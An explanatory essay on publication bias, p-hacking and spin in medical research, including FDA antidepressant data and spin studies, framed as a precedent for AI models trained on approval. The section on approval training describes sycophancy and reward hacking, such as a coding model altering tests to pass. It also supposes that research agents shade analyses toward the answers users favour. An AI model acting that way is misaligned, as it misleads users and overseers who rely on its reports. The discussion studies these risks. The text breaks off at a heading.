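# Spin, Hype and Publication Bias as Precedents for AI Research Trained on Approval

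## How research wins approval, and how AI models are trained on it

Meta-research is the study of how scientists fund, run, analyse and publish their work, and how often the results hold up. Much of it concerns how research wins approval. A study reaches the public only after a series of people have judged it worth funding, signing off, publishing or reading, and those people tend to prefer clear positive findings to unclear or negative ones. Meta-researchers have measured how this preference affects the published record. Some trials are never published, and some papers draw conclusions stronger than their data support. These findings are now relevant to artificial intelligence too, because developers train AI assistants directly on approval, using ratings of their answers from human or machine judges, and because scientists have begun to use those assistants to analyse their data.

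### One study, from question to publication

In an invented example, a research group thinks a new compound lowers blood pressure and plans to test it against a placebo. The group needs money before it can start the trial, so the first approval it needs is a funder's. A public agency will want a promising idea, and a company that owns the compound will also have a commercial stake in the result. Funders can influence the choice of question, the comparison treatment and the decision to publish. Sponsorship bias is the resulting tendency of funded research to favour the funder's interests.

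The group randomly assigns patients to the compound or a placebo and measures their blood pressure after twelve weeks. Patients on the compound average 3 points lower. But blood pressure varies from person to person, so a random split would leave some difference between the groups even if the compound did nothing. Statisticians therefore start from a null hypothesis, usually that the treatment has no effect, and measure how far the data depart from it. The p-value is the probability of a departure at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation are correct. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is 0.05 (5%) or lower.

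*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) gives a relevant example of two imaginary trials that both find a difference of 3. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary across repetitions of the trial, is 2 in trial A and 1 in trial B. Halving it would ordinarily take about four times as many patients. The p-value is 0.13 in A and 0.003 in B, so one group has a significant finding and the other does not, although both trials estimate the same effect for the compound.

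Statistical power is the probability, calculated before a study, that its test will give a significant result if an effect of a stated size is real. Suppose the compound truly lowers blood pressure by 3 points. To be significant at the 5% level, a difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. That is 3.92 points in trial A, which will reach it about 32% of the time, and 1.96 points in trial B, which will reach it about 85% of the time. Trial A will therefore give a non-significant result about two times in three even though the compound works, and any significant result it gives will overstate the benefit by at least 30%.

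Trials as weak as A are common in some fields. *A Systematic Review on the Evolution of Power Analysis Practices* cites a review of 200 psychology meta-analyses, covering nearly 8,000 papers, that found median power just above 36%. Even at 80% power, the usual target, Greenland and colleagues calculate that two studies of the same real effect will both reach significance at most 64% of the time, and that in about one pair in three, only one study will.

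Suppose the group has run trial A and got a p-value of 0.13. The co-authors must now agree on what the paper will claim, and some of them have reasons to want a stronger result. A senior scientist has argued for the compound for years, and a doctoral student needs a publication. They could defensibly drop the patients who missed doses, adjust for age, or use the reading from week eight. P-hacking is trying several analyses and reporting one that reaches statistical significance, and each additional analysis makes a significant result by chance more likely. P-hacking also invalidates the p-value because, as Greenland and colleagues stress, the calculation assumes that nobody used intermediate results to decide which analyses to present. If somebody did, a small p-value may reflect only that selection.

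None of this requires bad faith. Analysts make many choices that they would have made differently had the data come out differently, which the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called a "garden of forking paths". *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) discusses a 2018 project in which 29 research teams analysed the same dataset to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. The teams' estimates ranged from an odds ratio of 0.89 to one of 2.93, where 1 means no difference. Neither prior beliefs nor expertise explained the spread, and the teams had little to gain from any particular answer. The true answer is unknown, so some of the divergence may be legitimate disagreement. But such a wide spread among honest analysts leaves plenty of room for a preference for one answer to influence the result.

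Two more distortions enter when the group decides what the paper is about. The trial also recorded weight, heart rate and sleep, and sleep improved. Selective outcome reporting means choosing which outcomes to report, or which to call primary, after seeing the results. Here the group would make sleep the main outcome and move blood pressure to a supplementary file. HARKing, short for hypothesizing after the results are known, means presenting a hypothesis formed that way as if it had come first. The group would do this by writing in the introduction that they had always expected the compound to help people sleep.

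A paper's abstract can also contain spin, which is wording or emphasis, deliberate or not, that makes a result look more favourable than the data show. The abstract for trial A might describe an encouraging trend towards lower blood pressure, even if every figure in the paper is accurate.

The group may also decide not to submit at all. Publication bias, the tendency for studies with positive or significant results to be published more often than studies without them, begins with the authors. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal called it the file drawer problem, after the place where the unsubmitted studies end up (*Preventing the ends from justifying the means*). In the survey reported in *The state of null results*, 85% of some 11,000 researchers thought it important to share null results. Of those who had obtained one, 68% had shared it in some form and 30% had submitted it to a journal.

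When researchers do submit a paper, an editor can reject it at once (a desk rejection) or send it to reviewers. Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking P-Hacking and Publication Bias*, obtained the submissions to an economics journal, the *Journal of Human Resources*, and followed their test statistics through peer review. The test statistics in initial submissions already bunched around the significance thresholds. They bunched more in the manuscripts that editors desk-rejected than in those sent to reviewers, so editors seem to have turned away some of the borderline results. Reviewers, by contrast, gave better recommendations to papers with significant findings. Peer review had little net effect on the distribution of test statistics.

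Brodeur and colleagues use "publication bias" only for what reviewers and editors do and "p-hacking" for what authors do. The definition given above is wider and also covers studies that authors leave in the file drawer. Under either definition, the data from Brodeur and colleagues suggest that most of the bunching arises before submission, at least in one journal in one discipline.

Authors who distort their work before any reviewer has seen it probably do so because they know, or think they know, what reviewers like. *The Null Result Penalty* (Chopra, Haaland and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with economists that varied whether a study had found a null result and held its other features constant. Respondents gave the null version a 14.1-percentage-point lower chance of publication than the significant version, or about a quarter less, as the team reported on the economics site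 VoxEU. They also rated its quality lower and thought its estimates less precise, although the precision was the same. Journal editors and PhD students showed penalties of similar size. The experiment measured expectations and opinions, and actual acceptance rates may differ less. But a researcher who expects the penalty has a reason to distort the work before submitting it.

Once a paper is published, its readers include other scientists, doctors, journalists and the committee that decides on the next grant. Many of them misread the p-value that helped get it published. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, clinicians and teachers of methodology, and found misunderstandings in every group. People mistook the p-value for the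 probability that a hypothesis is true, or assumed that a significant effect was an important one. The statistician Ronald Fisher originally proposed a level like 0.05 to mark results worth further attention. Readers who treat it as proof give a significant paper more credit than its authors may have claimed, and that credit helps win funding for the next study.

### Training a model on approval

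An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude begins as a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Such a model can continue a sentence, but it does not reliably answer questions usefully. Developers then use approval training, which trains the model to produce outputs that human or AI evaluators rate highly. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback.

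To train a model on approval, developers start by collecting many comparisons. In each, an evaluator sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The evaluator may be a paid contractor, a user of the product, or another AI model working from written criteria.

They use the choices to build a reward model, a second program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. In the standard version the two scores, r_A and r_B, imply a probability that an evaluator will prefer answer A to answer B:

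P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If A and B have equal scores, the evaluator is equally likely to choose either. If A scores one point higher, the evaluator will choose it about 73% of the time. The developers adjust the reward model to make the evaluators' actual choices as probable as possible.

In the last step the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm changes the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the assistant's earlier behaviour, and a setting often written β fixes how heavy the penalty is. (Some developers skip the separate reward model and adjust the assistant on the comparisons directly.)

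This procedure can turn a small preference among evaluators into a large one in the assistant. Suppose the assistant can write up trial A in two ways, one reporting no significant effect and the other a promising reduction, and that evaluators who have not seen the data pick the rosier version 55% of the time. The reward model will then score that version about 0.2 higher. If the assistant at first wrote the two versions equally often, full optimization multiplies the odds of the rosier one by e^(0.2/β). With β at 0.1, a value chosen for illustration, that is a factor of about 7.4, and the assistant ends up writing the rosier version roughly 88% of the time. If evaluators instead preferred the careful version 55% of the time, the assistant would write that one 88% of the time. Real training runs are messier and stop short of the optimum, but the result still depends heavily on which way evaluators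 lean when they cannot check the answer.

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to say what its user or evaluator seems to want. Allen and Peterson describe how approval training could produce it. If evaluators sometimes prefer answers that match their expectations, training will reward responsiveness to those expectations. They cite work from 2023 that found sycophancy across several families of models, which suggests a common cause in how developers make them. Reward hacking is the broader term for obtaining a high score by means the model's designers did not intend. For example, a coding model rewarded for passing tests may learn to alter the tests. Sycophancy is a case of reward hacking when the score is somebody's approval and agreement is the easy way to get it. P-hacking is a fair human counterpart, since researchers who do it pursue a number that is only meant to indicate a discovery.

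Developers also train models on tasks that a computer can mark, such as code that must run or mathematics problems with known answers, where the marks do not depend on an evaluator's taste. But the conclusion of a data analysis seldom has a known correct answer to check it against.

### Two kinds of pressure

A research agent is an AI system that writes and runs code, analyses the results and reports findings with little supervision. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March and found that 81% had used AI in research, while 20% (39% of the economists) used a coding agent more than once a week. Anthropic sells such an agent and recruited respondents by offering them access to it, so these shares are probably too high. PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026)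 summarizes an April and May survey of 322 public-policy researchers, 29% of whom had used AI coding tools, a looser category.

If human researchers under approval pressure produce known distortions, what should one expect of a model that its developers have optimized for approval directly?

There are reasons to expect less distortion from AI models than from human researchers. As Allen and Peterson point out, a model has no tenure to win and no theory of its own to defend, and several of the motives in the story of trial A come from having a career. Greater ability might also protect a model. An analyst who can tell signal from noise in data may recognize a hint about the desired answer as noise, and a well-founded conclusion should be harder to dislodge than a guess. Developers also train models to resist manipulation, and that resistance might carry over to subtler pressure.

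On the other hand, AI models may favour welcome results because they learn from text written largely by researchers with careers to advance and theories to defend, and are then trained on approval. Greater ability may make this worse. An analyst who knows ten defensible ways to run a regression can choose one that gives the welcome answer, which an analyst who knows only one cannot do. A more capable model is also better at inferring what answer a user wants. Allen and Peterson regard the effect of ability as theoretically open, though in their own experiment the more accurate models often shifted more readily towards the answer that a prompt favoured.

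Trial A had to get past co-authors, an editor and reviewers, some of whom had reasons to doubt it. The first person to judge an AI assistant's write-up is the scientist who asked for it, who often has the most to gain from a good result. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study of ChatGPT use by 1,819 academic scientists, found that the scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about one request in three. The scientists may well have checked other answers outside the conversation, where the study had no data.

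## Antidepressant trials: what the regulator saw and what journals printed

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States cannot hide a failed trial from the regulator as easily as the group in the invented blood-pressure example could hide trial A. It must register every trial it intends to use in support of its application with the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Each trial's protocol, a plan written before the first patient enrols, names the primary outcome and the method of analysis. When the company applies, it must report the results of the planned analysis and hand over raw data, which FDA statisticians analyse themselves. This also makes it hard for the company to present an outcome that happened to look better as the main one.

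In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) checked the medical literature against the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004. From the reviews they extracted every randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled trial of short-term treatment at doses the agency later approved. There were 74 such trials, with 12,564 patients. They looked for a journal article on each trial, first in databases and reference lists, then by asking the company, and finally by certified letter. Few articles named a primary outcome, so they used the first drug–placebo comparison reported in the results.

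The FDA's record is incomplete. It contains only trials run before approval (or before a change of label), while *Effectiveness of antidepressants* (Ioannidis, 2008) puts the number of randomized antidepressant trials at over a thousand. The agency also does not release everything it holds. Kirsch, Deacon and colleagues requested similar files for *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* (2008) and found no average scores for nine trials that had failed to show a significant benefit. Turner and colleagues worked around such missing data by calculating effects from p-values and sample sizes, approximating where the FDA gave only a range for the p-value.

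### What happened to the 74 trials

The FDA judged 38 trials positive, meaning the drug beat placebo on the planned primary outcome, and 24 negative. Turner and colleagues classed the other 12 as questionable, mostly because they missed significance on the primary outcome but reached it on several secondary ones.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA | Not published |
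|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

The FDA judged 38 of 74 antidepressant trials positive (51%), while journal articles presented 48 of 51 as positive (94%).

The drugs also looked stronger in the journals. Turner and colleagues compared trials that used different scales by expressing each result as an effect size, the difference between the drug and placebo averages divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores. The average effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, a typical patient on the drug did better than about 62% of placebo patients according to the FDA's data and about 66% according to the journals. Effect inflation is the amount by which published effect sizes exceed the true ones because of selection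 for significance. If the FDA's figure is taken as the true one, effect inflation was 32% overall, and it varied widely by drug.

| Drug | Effect size, FDA | Effect size, journals | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nefazodone | 0.26 | 0.44 | 69% |
| Sertraline | 0.26 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Mirtazapine | 0.35 | 0.57 | 61% |
| Bupropion SR | 0.17 | 0.27 | 55% |
| Paroxetine | 0.42 | 0.59 | 40% |
| Duloxetine | 0.30 | 0.40 | 33% |
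| Venlafaxine | 0.40 | 0.51 | 28% |
| Venlafaxine XR | 0.40 | 0.51 | 27% |
| Citalopram | 0.24 | 0.30 | 25% |
| Escitalopram | 0.31 | 0.36 | 16% |
| Fluoxetine | 0.26 | 0.29 | 14% |
| Paroxetine CR | 0.32 | 0.36 | 11% |
| All drugs | 0.31 | 0.41 | 32% |

Because the inflation varied from drug to drug, it also distorted comparisons between them. Mirtazapine's effect was about twice fluoxetine's in the journals but only about a third larger in the FDA's data.

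Inflated effect sizes also mislead researchers planning new trials. A researcher who trusted the journals' effect size of 0.41 would calculate that a trial needs 94 patients per group for 80% power. If the true effect is 0.31, that trial has about 57% power and would miss the effect more than four times in ten.

### Missing trials and rewritten ones

If the 23 unpublished trials had still been missing but journals had reported the other 51 in agreement with the FDA, readers would have seen 37 positive trials out of 51, or 73%. The missing trials therefore raised the share of positive results from 51% to 73%, and the 11 rewritten trials raised it from 73% to 94%. (If the rewritten trials are counted first, they account for 15 points of the rise and the missing trials for 28.) Effect sizes were inflated in both ways too. In the FDA's data, the effect size was 0.37 for the published trials and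 0.31 for all trials, so the missing trials account for about 0.06 of the inflation. The remaining 0.04 comes from differences between what the FDA and the journals reported for the same trials. These differences account for all the inflation for fluoxetine and paroxetine CR, which had no unpublished trials.

In each of the 11 rewritten trials, the planned primary outcome was not significant, and the article presented a different, positive result as if it were the main one. Nine articles left out the planned outcome, and two gave it less prominence. Some authors had a defence, because six of the trials were questionable, and questionable trials often had significant secondary results. Turner and colleagues object to choosing among analyses after seeing the results, but they do not claim that the method agreed with the FDA was always the best one.

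Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies and authors never submitted the missing trials or journals rejected them. They may also have overcounted the unpublished trials, because they excluded articles that covered several trials at once. Responsibility is easier to trace for the trials rewritten to look positive, because whoever wrote those articles put the positive result first.

Selective outcome reporting also occurs outside antidepressant trials. *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2004) compared the published articles from 102 trials in many areas of medicine with their protocols, which two Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. Of the 82 trials that defined a primary outcome, 51 (62%) had changed, added or dropped at least one between protocol and article. Among efficacy outcomes,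 the odds of full reporting were 2.4 times as high for statistically significant results as for nonsignificant ones. Among harm outcomes, they were 4.7 times as high. *Identifying outcome reporting bias in randomised trials on PubMed*, which covered a broader set of published trials, found an odds ratio of about 2 for both efficacy and harm outcomes.

Chan and colleagues also asked the trialists whether they had left out any outcomes. Of the 49 who replied, 42 said no, but the documents showed that all 42 were wrong. Some may have forgotten, since the protocols were eight or nine years old, but asking researchers is still a poor way to find unreported outcomes. Chan and colleagues found no significant link between the size of the bias and who had paid for the trial, although their sample was too small to rule one out.

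### Spin and citations

Readers can still miss a negative result after a journal publishes it as negative. In *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, de Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018) followed 105 antidepressant trials, the original 74 plus 31 trials of newer drugs, through each stage where a negative result can disappear. The FDA had judged 52 of them (50%) negative or questionable.

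Journals published 77 of the 105 trials, and 25 of those (32%) were negative. Ten of the 25 appeared as positive because their authors had omitted unfavourable outcomes or switched primary and secondary ones, which left 15 (19% of the 77) reported as negative. Ten of these had spin in the abstract, either a claim that the drug worked or a milder suggestion, such as a numerical advantage over placebo. Another had no abstract but described a "trend for efficacy" in its discussion. Four of the 77 articles (5%) stated plainly that the drug had not beaten placebo. In one spun article, the primary outcome had a p-value of 0.10, but the authors concluded that fluoxetine was significantly better than placebo.

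De Vries and colleagues counted ten switched trials out of 105, while the 2008 team counted 11 out of 74, so the two teams must have classified some trials differently. Both found that most negative results did not appear in journals as negative.

Positive trials also received 92 citations on average, compared with 32 for negative trials. The positive trials appeared in journals with a higher median impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles), which may explain part of the gap. Negative trials with spin received an average of 36 citations and those without spin received 25, but there were so few of these articles that the difference could easily be due to chance.

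Psychotherapy trials, which usually have no drug company behind them, show much the same pattern. *Does Publication Bias Inflate the Apparent Efficacy of Psychological Treatment* started from a list of grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Of the 55 funded trials that began, 13 never led to a publication. Adding unpublished data obtained from the investigators lowered psychotherapy's effect size against control conditions from 0.52 to 0.39. This 25% drop is close to the 24% drop for antidepressants when the FDA's data replace the journals' data.

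### The newer drugs

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013, with 30 trials and 13,747 patients. The FDA again judged half the trials positive, and all 15 of those appeared in journals as positive. Of the 15 negative trials, seven (47%) appeared as negative, up from 11% for the older drugs, and six never appeared. A single article pooled the remaining two, both trials of desvenlafaxine, and reported a significant result after handling patients who dropped out by a method other than the planned one. When Turner and colleagues pooled the same two trials by the planned method, the effect was 0.10 and not significant.

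Effect inflation also shrank, from 0.10 for the older drugs to 0.05 for the newer ones (0.29 in the journals against 0.24 in the FDA's data). All of the remaining inflation came from vilazodone and desvenlafaxine, and none from the two most recent drugs, levomilnacipran and vortioxetine. A second analysis, limited to doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, found no inflation for any of the four. But the agency approves the doses that worked in trials, so this analysis left out much of the negative evidence at risk of suppression.

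Registration probably helped negative results reach print. None of the six unpublished trials has a public registry number in Turner and colleagues' list. De Vries and colleagues found that every unpublished negative trial in their larger group had finished before 2004. All 25 trials that finished later were published, including nine negative ones. Medical journals began to demand advance registration in 2005, and a 2007 US law required it for most drug trials. Antidepressants had also attracted lawsuits and critical studies, and Turner and colleagues concede that reporting might have improved without the new rules. The newer trials were about three times as large as the old ones, which may have made their negative results easier to publish. These causes are hard to separate with only four drugs.

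### What the corrected effect means for patients

Kirsch's and Turner's teams published within weeks of each other and agreed on the numbers. Kirsch's team analysed 35 trials of four of the drugs and found an effect size of 0.32. On the Hamilton scale, a standard rating of depression, patients improved by 9.6 points on the drug and 7.8 on placebo, a difference of 1.8. Britain's National Institute for Clinical Excellence (NICE) had treated 3 points, or an effect size of 0.50, as the smallest difference that mattered clinically. Only trials whose patients started with very severe depression reached that threshold. Kirsch's team concluded that there was little evidence for prescribing the drugs to anyone else unless other treatments had failed.

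Turner and Rosenthal (2008), in *Efficacy of antidepressants*, replied that the two sets of results were in "excellent agreement" but that the interpretations differed. In their analysis, all 12 drugs were superior to placebo. As with trial A, a non-significant result need not mean that the drug doesn't work, especially since the typical older trial had only about 150 patients.

The argument since then has mostly been about the threshold. A blog post, *what aspirin can tell us about the value of antidepressants*, points out that 0.50 began as the psychologist Jacob Cohen's rough landmark for a "medium" effect, which he admitted he had chosen by intuition. *Placebo effect in the treatment with antidepressants*, a German-language review, applies a stricter test and says that a relevant difference is usually more than 4 to 6 Hamilton points. *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant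 drugs for the acute treatment* (Cipriani, Furukawa and colleagues, 2018) found an effect of 0.30, which the review calls robust but small and of doubtful clinical relevance.

Defenders of the drugs also question the measurement. *Impact of chosen cutoff on response rate differences* found a wider gap between drug and placebo when the analysis used only the scale's item for depressed mood, or a six-item version, instead of all 17 items. Restricting the analysis to optimal doses also widened the gap. Fountoulakis, Veroniki and colleagues (2013) reanalysed Kirsch's data in *No role for initial severity on the efficacy of antidepressants* and rejected the claim that the benefit depends on how ill patients are at the start. Wadoo, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are antidepressants held to a different standard?* that many accepted medicines have effects of similar size, and that a modest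 average benefit can matter a great deal in a chronic or recurrent illness.

On this evidence the drugs work better than placebo, but their advantage is about a quarter smaller than the journals suggested. Whether that benefit is worth having depends on side effects, the alternatives and how much a patient values a small improvement. Complete publication would not have settled that question, but it would have given doctors and patients the correct estimate of the benefit when they discussed it.

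### An outside body held every result

The published articles alone would probably not have revealed the problem. A common check is the funnel plot, which sets each trial's effect against its precision and looks lopsided if small trials with poor results are missing. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* drew funnel plots from the published versions of Turner's trials. None of the plots for the 12 drugs looked lopsided by eye, although 60% of the sertraline trials were unpublished.

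Other outside records give researchers less information than the FDA's. The psychotherapy study identified trials from a list of grants, but it had to get the results from the investigators and could not measure outcome switching. Chan and colleagues had protocols from an ethics committee and could see which outcomes had changed. But the committee did not collect results, so they could not determine the significance of 22% of the efficacy outcomes and had to leave those out of their estimate of bias. The FDA had both the plan and the results for each trial, along with data to check the company's analysis.

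But the FDA's files alone were not enough to correct the journals. The agency approved fluoxetine in December 1987, and the comparison of all 12 drugs appeared in January 2008. For the eight older drugs, Turner's team got paper copies of the reviews from colleagues who had obtained them under the Freedom of Information Act.

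## Spin in abstracts and press releases

Turner's team needed the FDA's files to find the missing antidepressant trials. Spin is easier to catch, because the article itself usually contains the result that contradicts the conclusion. But Guo, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry*, point out that clinicians with little time or no access to the full text often rely on the abstract alone, and may even base treatment decisions on it.

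### How to spin a null result

*Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (Boutron et al., 2010) introduced a way to count spin in randomized trials whose primary outcome was not statistically significant. It defined spin as any reporting strategy that stressed the treatment's benefit despite that result or drew attention away from that result.

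Their classification, which Guo and colleagues call the most widely used, covers several strategies. Authors can focus on a different result that was significant, such as one for a secondary outcome, a subgroup of patients or the improvement within the treated group. They can present a non-significant difference as proof that two treatments are equivalent, or that a drug does no harm. They can also stress the benefit, and some recommend the treatment.

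Trial A, the invented blood-pressure trial, can serve as an example with a few more invented details. An honest abstract might read:

> We randomly assigned 196 adults with high blood pressure to the compound or a placebo for twelve weeks. Blood pressure, the primary outcome, fell by 9 points on the compound and 6 on placebo, a difference of 3 points (95% confidence interval −0.9 to 6.9; p = 0.13). Sleep, one of three secondary outcomes, improved more on the compound (p = 0.03). Eight patients on the compound and five on placebo reported dizziness. The trial did not show that the compound lowers blood pressure, but it did not rule out a worthwhile benefit.

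The confidence interval is the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. Here it runs from slightly worse than placebo to almost 7 points better. The spun abstract below uses the same data.

| Spun abstract, sentence by sentence | Device |
|---|---|
| "Blood pressure fell by 9 points in patients taking the compound (p < 0.001)." | Change within the treated group |
| "Patients over 65 did especially well, with a 7.5-point advantage over placebo (p = 0.04)." | Significant subgroup |
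| "The compound also significantly improved sleep." | Significant secondary outcome |
| "It was as safe as placebo." | Non-significant difference presented as equivalence |
| "The compound is an effective new treatment for high blood pressure." | Claim of benefit that ignores the primary outcome |
| "Doctors should consider it for older patients who sleep badly." | Recommendation to use the treatment |

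Every number in the spun version is correct. Blood pressure did fall by 9 points on the compound, but it also fell by 6 on placebo, and only the 3-point difference between the groups is evidence of the compound's effect. Suppose the over-65s were one of eight subgroups tested. Eight independent tests of a useless compound will produce at least one significant result about a third of the time. The safety claim rests on eight cases of dizziness against five, and those numbers are compatible with ten extra cases per hundred patients. To show equivalence, a trial must state in advance how large a difference would matter and recruit enough patients to rule it out.

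The classification also grades the level of spin in conclusions. The spun abstract above has a high level because its conclusion includes no uncertainty, no recommendation for further trials and no acknowledgement that the primary outcome was non-significant. Adding that larger trials were needed would reduce the level to moderate. Also acknowledging that the difference in blood pressure was not significant would reduce it to low, even if the sentences about sleep and older patients stayed.

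### How common spin is

Boutron's team examined 616 reports of randomized trials published in December 2006 and found 72 that met their criteria. Of these, 42 (58%) had spin in the abstract's conclusions and 13 (18%) had it in the title. Spin was slightly less common in the main text's conclusions, appearing in 36 articles (50%).

*Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* (Khan, Lateef and colleagues, 2019) applied the same method to 93 trials published in six leading journals between 2015 and 2017. It found spin in 53 abstracts (57%), including the conclusions of 45 (48%), and in 62 main texts (67%). So large trials in the most selective journals did not do much better than the 2006 sample.

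*Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (Singstock, Abdul Khader and colleagues, 2026) found spin in 25 of 71 trials (35%) of treatments for myeloma, a blood cancer. This lower rate is not clear evidence of improvement because the sample included successful trials, where spin was less common. Of the 22 trials with a non-significant primary outcome, 14 (64%) had spin, compared with 9 of the 46 successful ones (20%). With only 22 non-significant trials, the true rate among such trials could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, which is too wide a range to establish a trend. The most common form of spin was optimistic language, such as a "trend toward improvement".

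Spin doesn't seem to need a commercial sponsor. Khan and colleagues found no link between spin and industry funding or authors' declared conflicts of interest. In the myeloma trials, spin was more common in trials funded by non-profit bodies (8 of 12) than in those funded partly or wholly by companies (14 of 54). But company-funded trials were also more likely to have met their primary outcome, and the difference was no longer significant after Singstock and colleagues adjusted for that and other factors. *Are physiotherapists on guard to spot spin?* (Khanpara and Prakash, 2021) lists motives that almost any researcher could have: the time and money already spent, career prospects, future grants and professional reputation.

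### Why the rates differ

Guo and colleagues found spin in 40 of 51 paediatric dentistry abstracts (78%). *Spin in Randomized Controlled Trials in Obstetrics and Gynecology* (Chow, Huang and colleagues, 2022) found it in 31 of 59 articles (53%), counting the main text as well as the abstract. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) reviewed 35 studies of spin, in which the rate for the main text of trials ranged from 19% to 100%.

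Much of this range comes from differences in the kinds of research the studies examined. Some included successful trials, where there is less reason for spin, and others included studies without random assignment, where spin usually means claiming that a treatment caused an improvement. When Chiu and colleagues looked only at trials that were designed to show that one treatment was better and had a nonsignificant primary outcome, the rates of spin in abstracts ranged from 40% to 68%.

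Differences between journals probably explain some of the remaining variation. In Khan's sample, abstracts in the *Journal of the American College of Cardiology* had more spin than those in *JAMA* or the *New England Journal of Medicine*, although each journal contributed few articles. Trial size may matter too. Half of the cardiovascular trials had more than 1,000 patients, while about three-quarters of the dental trials in Guo and colleagues' sample had 100 or fewer. Small trials give wide confidence intervals, which leave more room for an optimistic interpretation.

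The raters also differ. Two people usually read each article separately and then settle their disagreements. In Khan's review, agreement before discussion ranged from 0.64 to 0.79, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good but leaves a fair number of disputed cases. Of the 34 studies in Chiu's review, 23 used a checklist the researchers had made themselves, and only two hid the article's authors, funder or journal from the raters. A difference of ten percentage points between two fields may therefore reflect only different raters or checklists.

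### Whether spin changes readers' minds

The clearest test of the effect of spin on professional readers is the SPIIN trial, which Boutron and colleagues (2014) reported in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*. They took published abstracts of cancer trials that had a non-significant primary outcome and a spun conclusion, and wrote a second version of each without the spin. They randomly assigned 300 clinicians with experience running or reviewing research to read one version. The clinicians rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely).

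Clinicians rated treatments more favorably after reading abstracts with spin (an average of 3.6) than abstracts without it (2.9), according to The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*. The difference of 0.71 is small (confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). Those who read the spun abstracts also rated the trials as less rigorous (4.5 against 5.1) and were more interested in reading the full article. They seem to have noticed that something was wrong but still thought better of the treatment.

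A trial in Japan found no such effect. *Influence of overstated abstract conclusions on clinicians* randomly assigned 622 primary care physicians to abstracts with or without an overstated conclusion. The two groups' ratings of the benefit differed by only 0.07, and the confidence interval (−0.28 to 0.42) excludes an effect as large as the one in SPIIN. The physicians did judge the overstated conclusions to be less valid. The results probably differ because some of the spun abstracts in SPIIN reported the primary outcome incompletely, whereas the Japanese abstracts gave it clearly, which may have helped physicians discount the overstatement.

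Patients who read about research in the news have less information to judge it by. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news*, Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019) collected 30 widely shared news stories that contained spin and rewrote each without it. They recruited 900 people, nearly all of them patients, from a large online health community and asked them almost the same question as in SPIIN.

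| Readers | Material | Average with spin | Average without spin | Difference | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 clinicians | Abstracts of cancer trials | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.7 | about 0.25 |
| 300 patients and others | News of animal or laboratory studies | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 300 patients and others | News of early trials without random assignment | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
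| 300 patients and others | News of late-stage randomized trials | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 | 0.9 |

(The figure of 0.25 for the clinicians is an estimate from the confidence interval.)

The effect on patients was therefore about three times as large as the effect on clinicians. Part of the effect on patients may come from how the researchers prepared the stories. They chose stories with a lot of spin and added warnings to the rewritten versions, such as a statement that fewer than 1% of drugs tested on animals or cells are approved for patients. Neutral wording without the warnings might have had a smaller effect. Only about 1% of the people invited took part, and the trials measured opinions immediately after reading, and those opinions may not last. Still, more than half of the participants said they relied on health news to make decisions about their health.

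Peer reviewers could remove spin before publication, but they often miss it. *The presence of spin in systematic reviews focused on diabetic neuropathy* cites a study in which reviewers failed to identify spin in nearly 80% of the papers they reviewed. In that study, 15% of the reviewers also asked authors to add spin to the abstract's conclusion.

### From the abstract to the news

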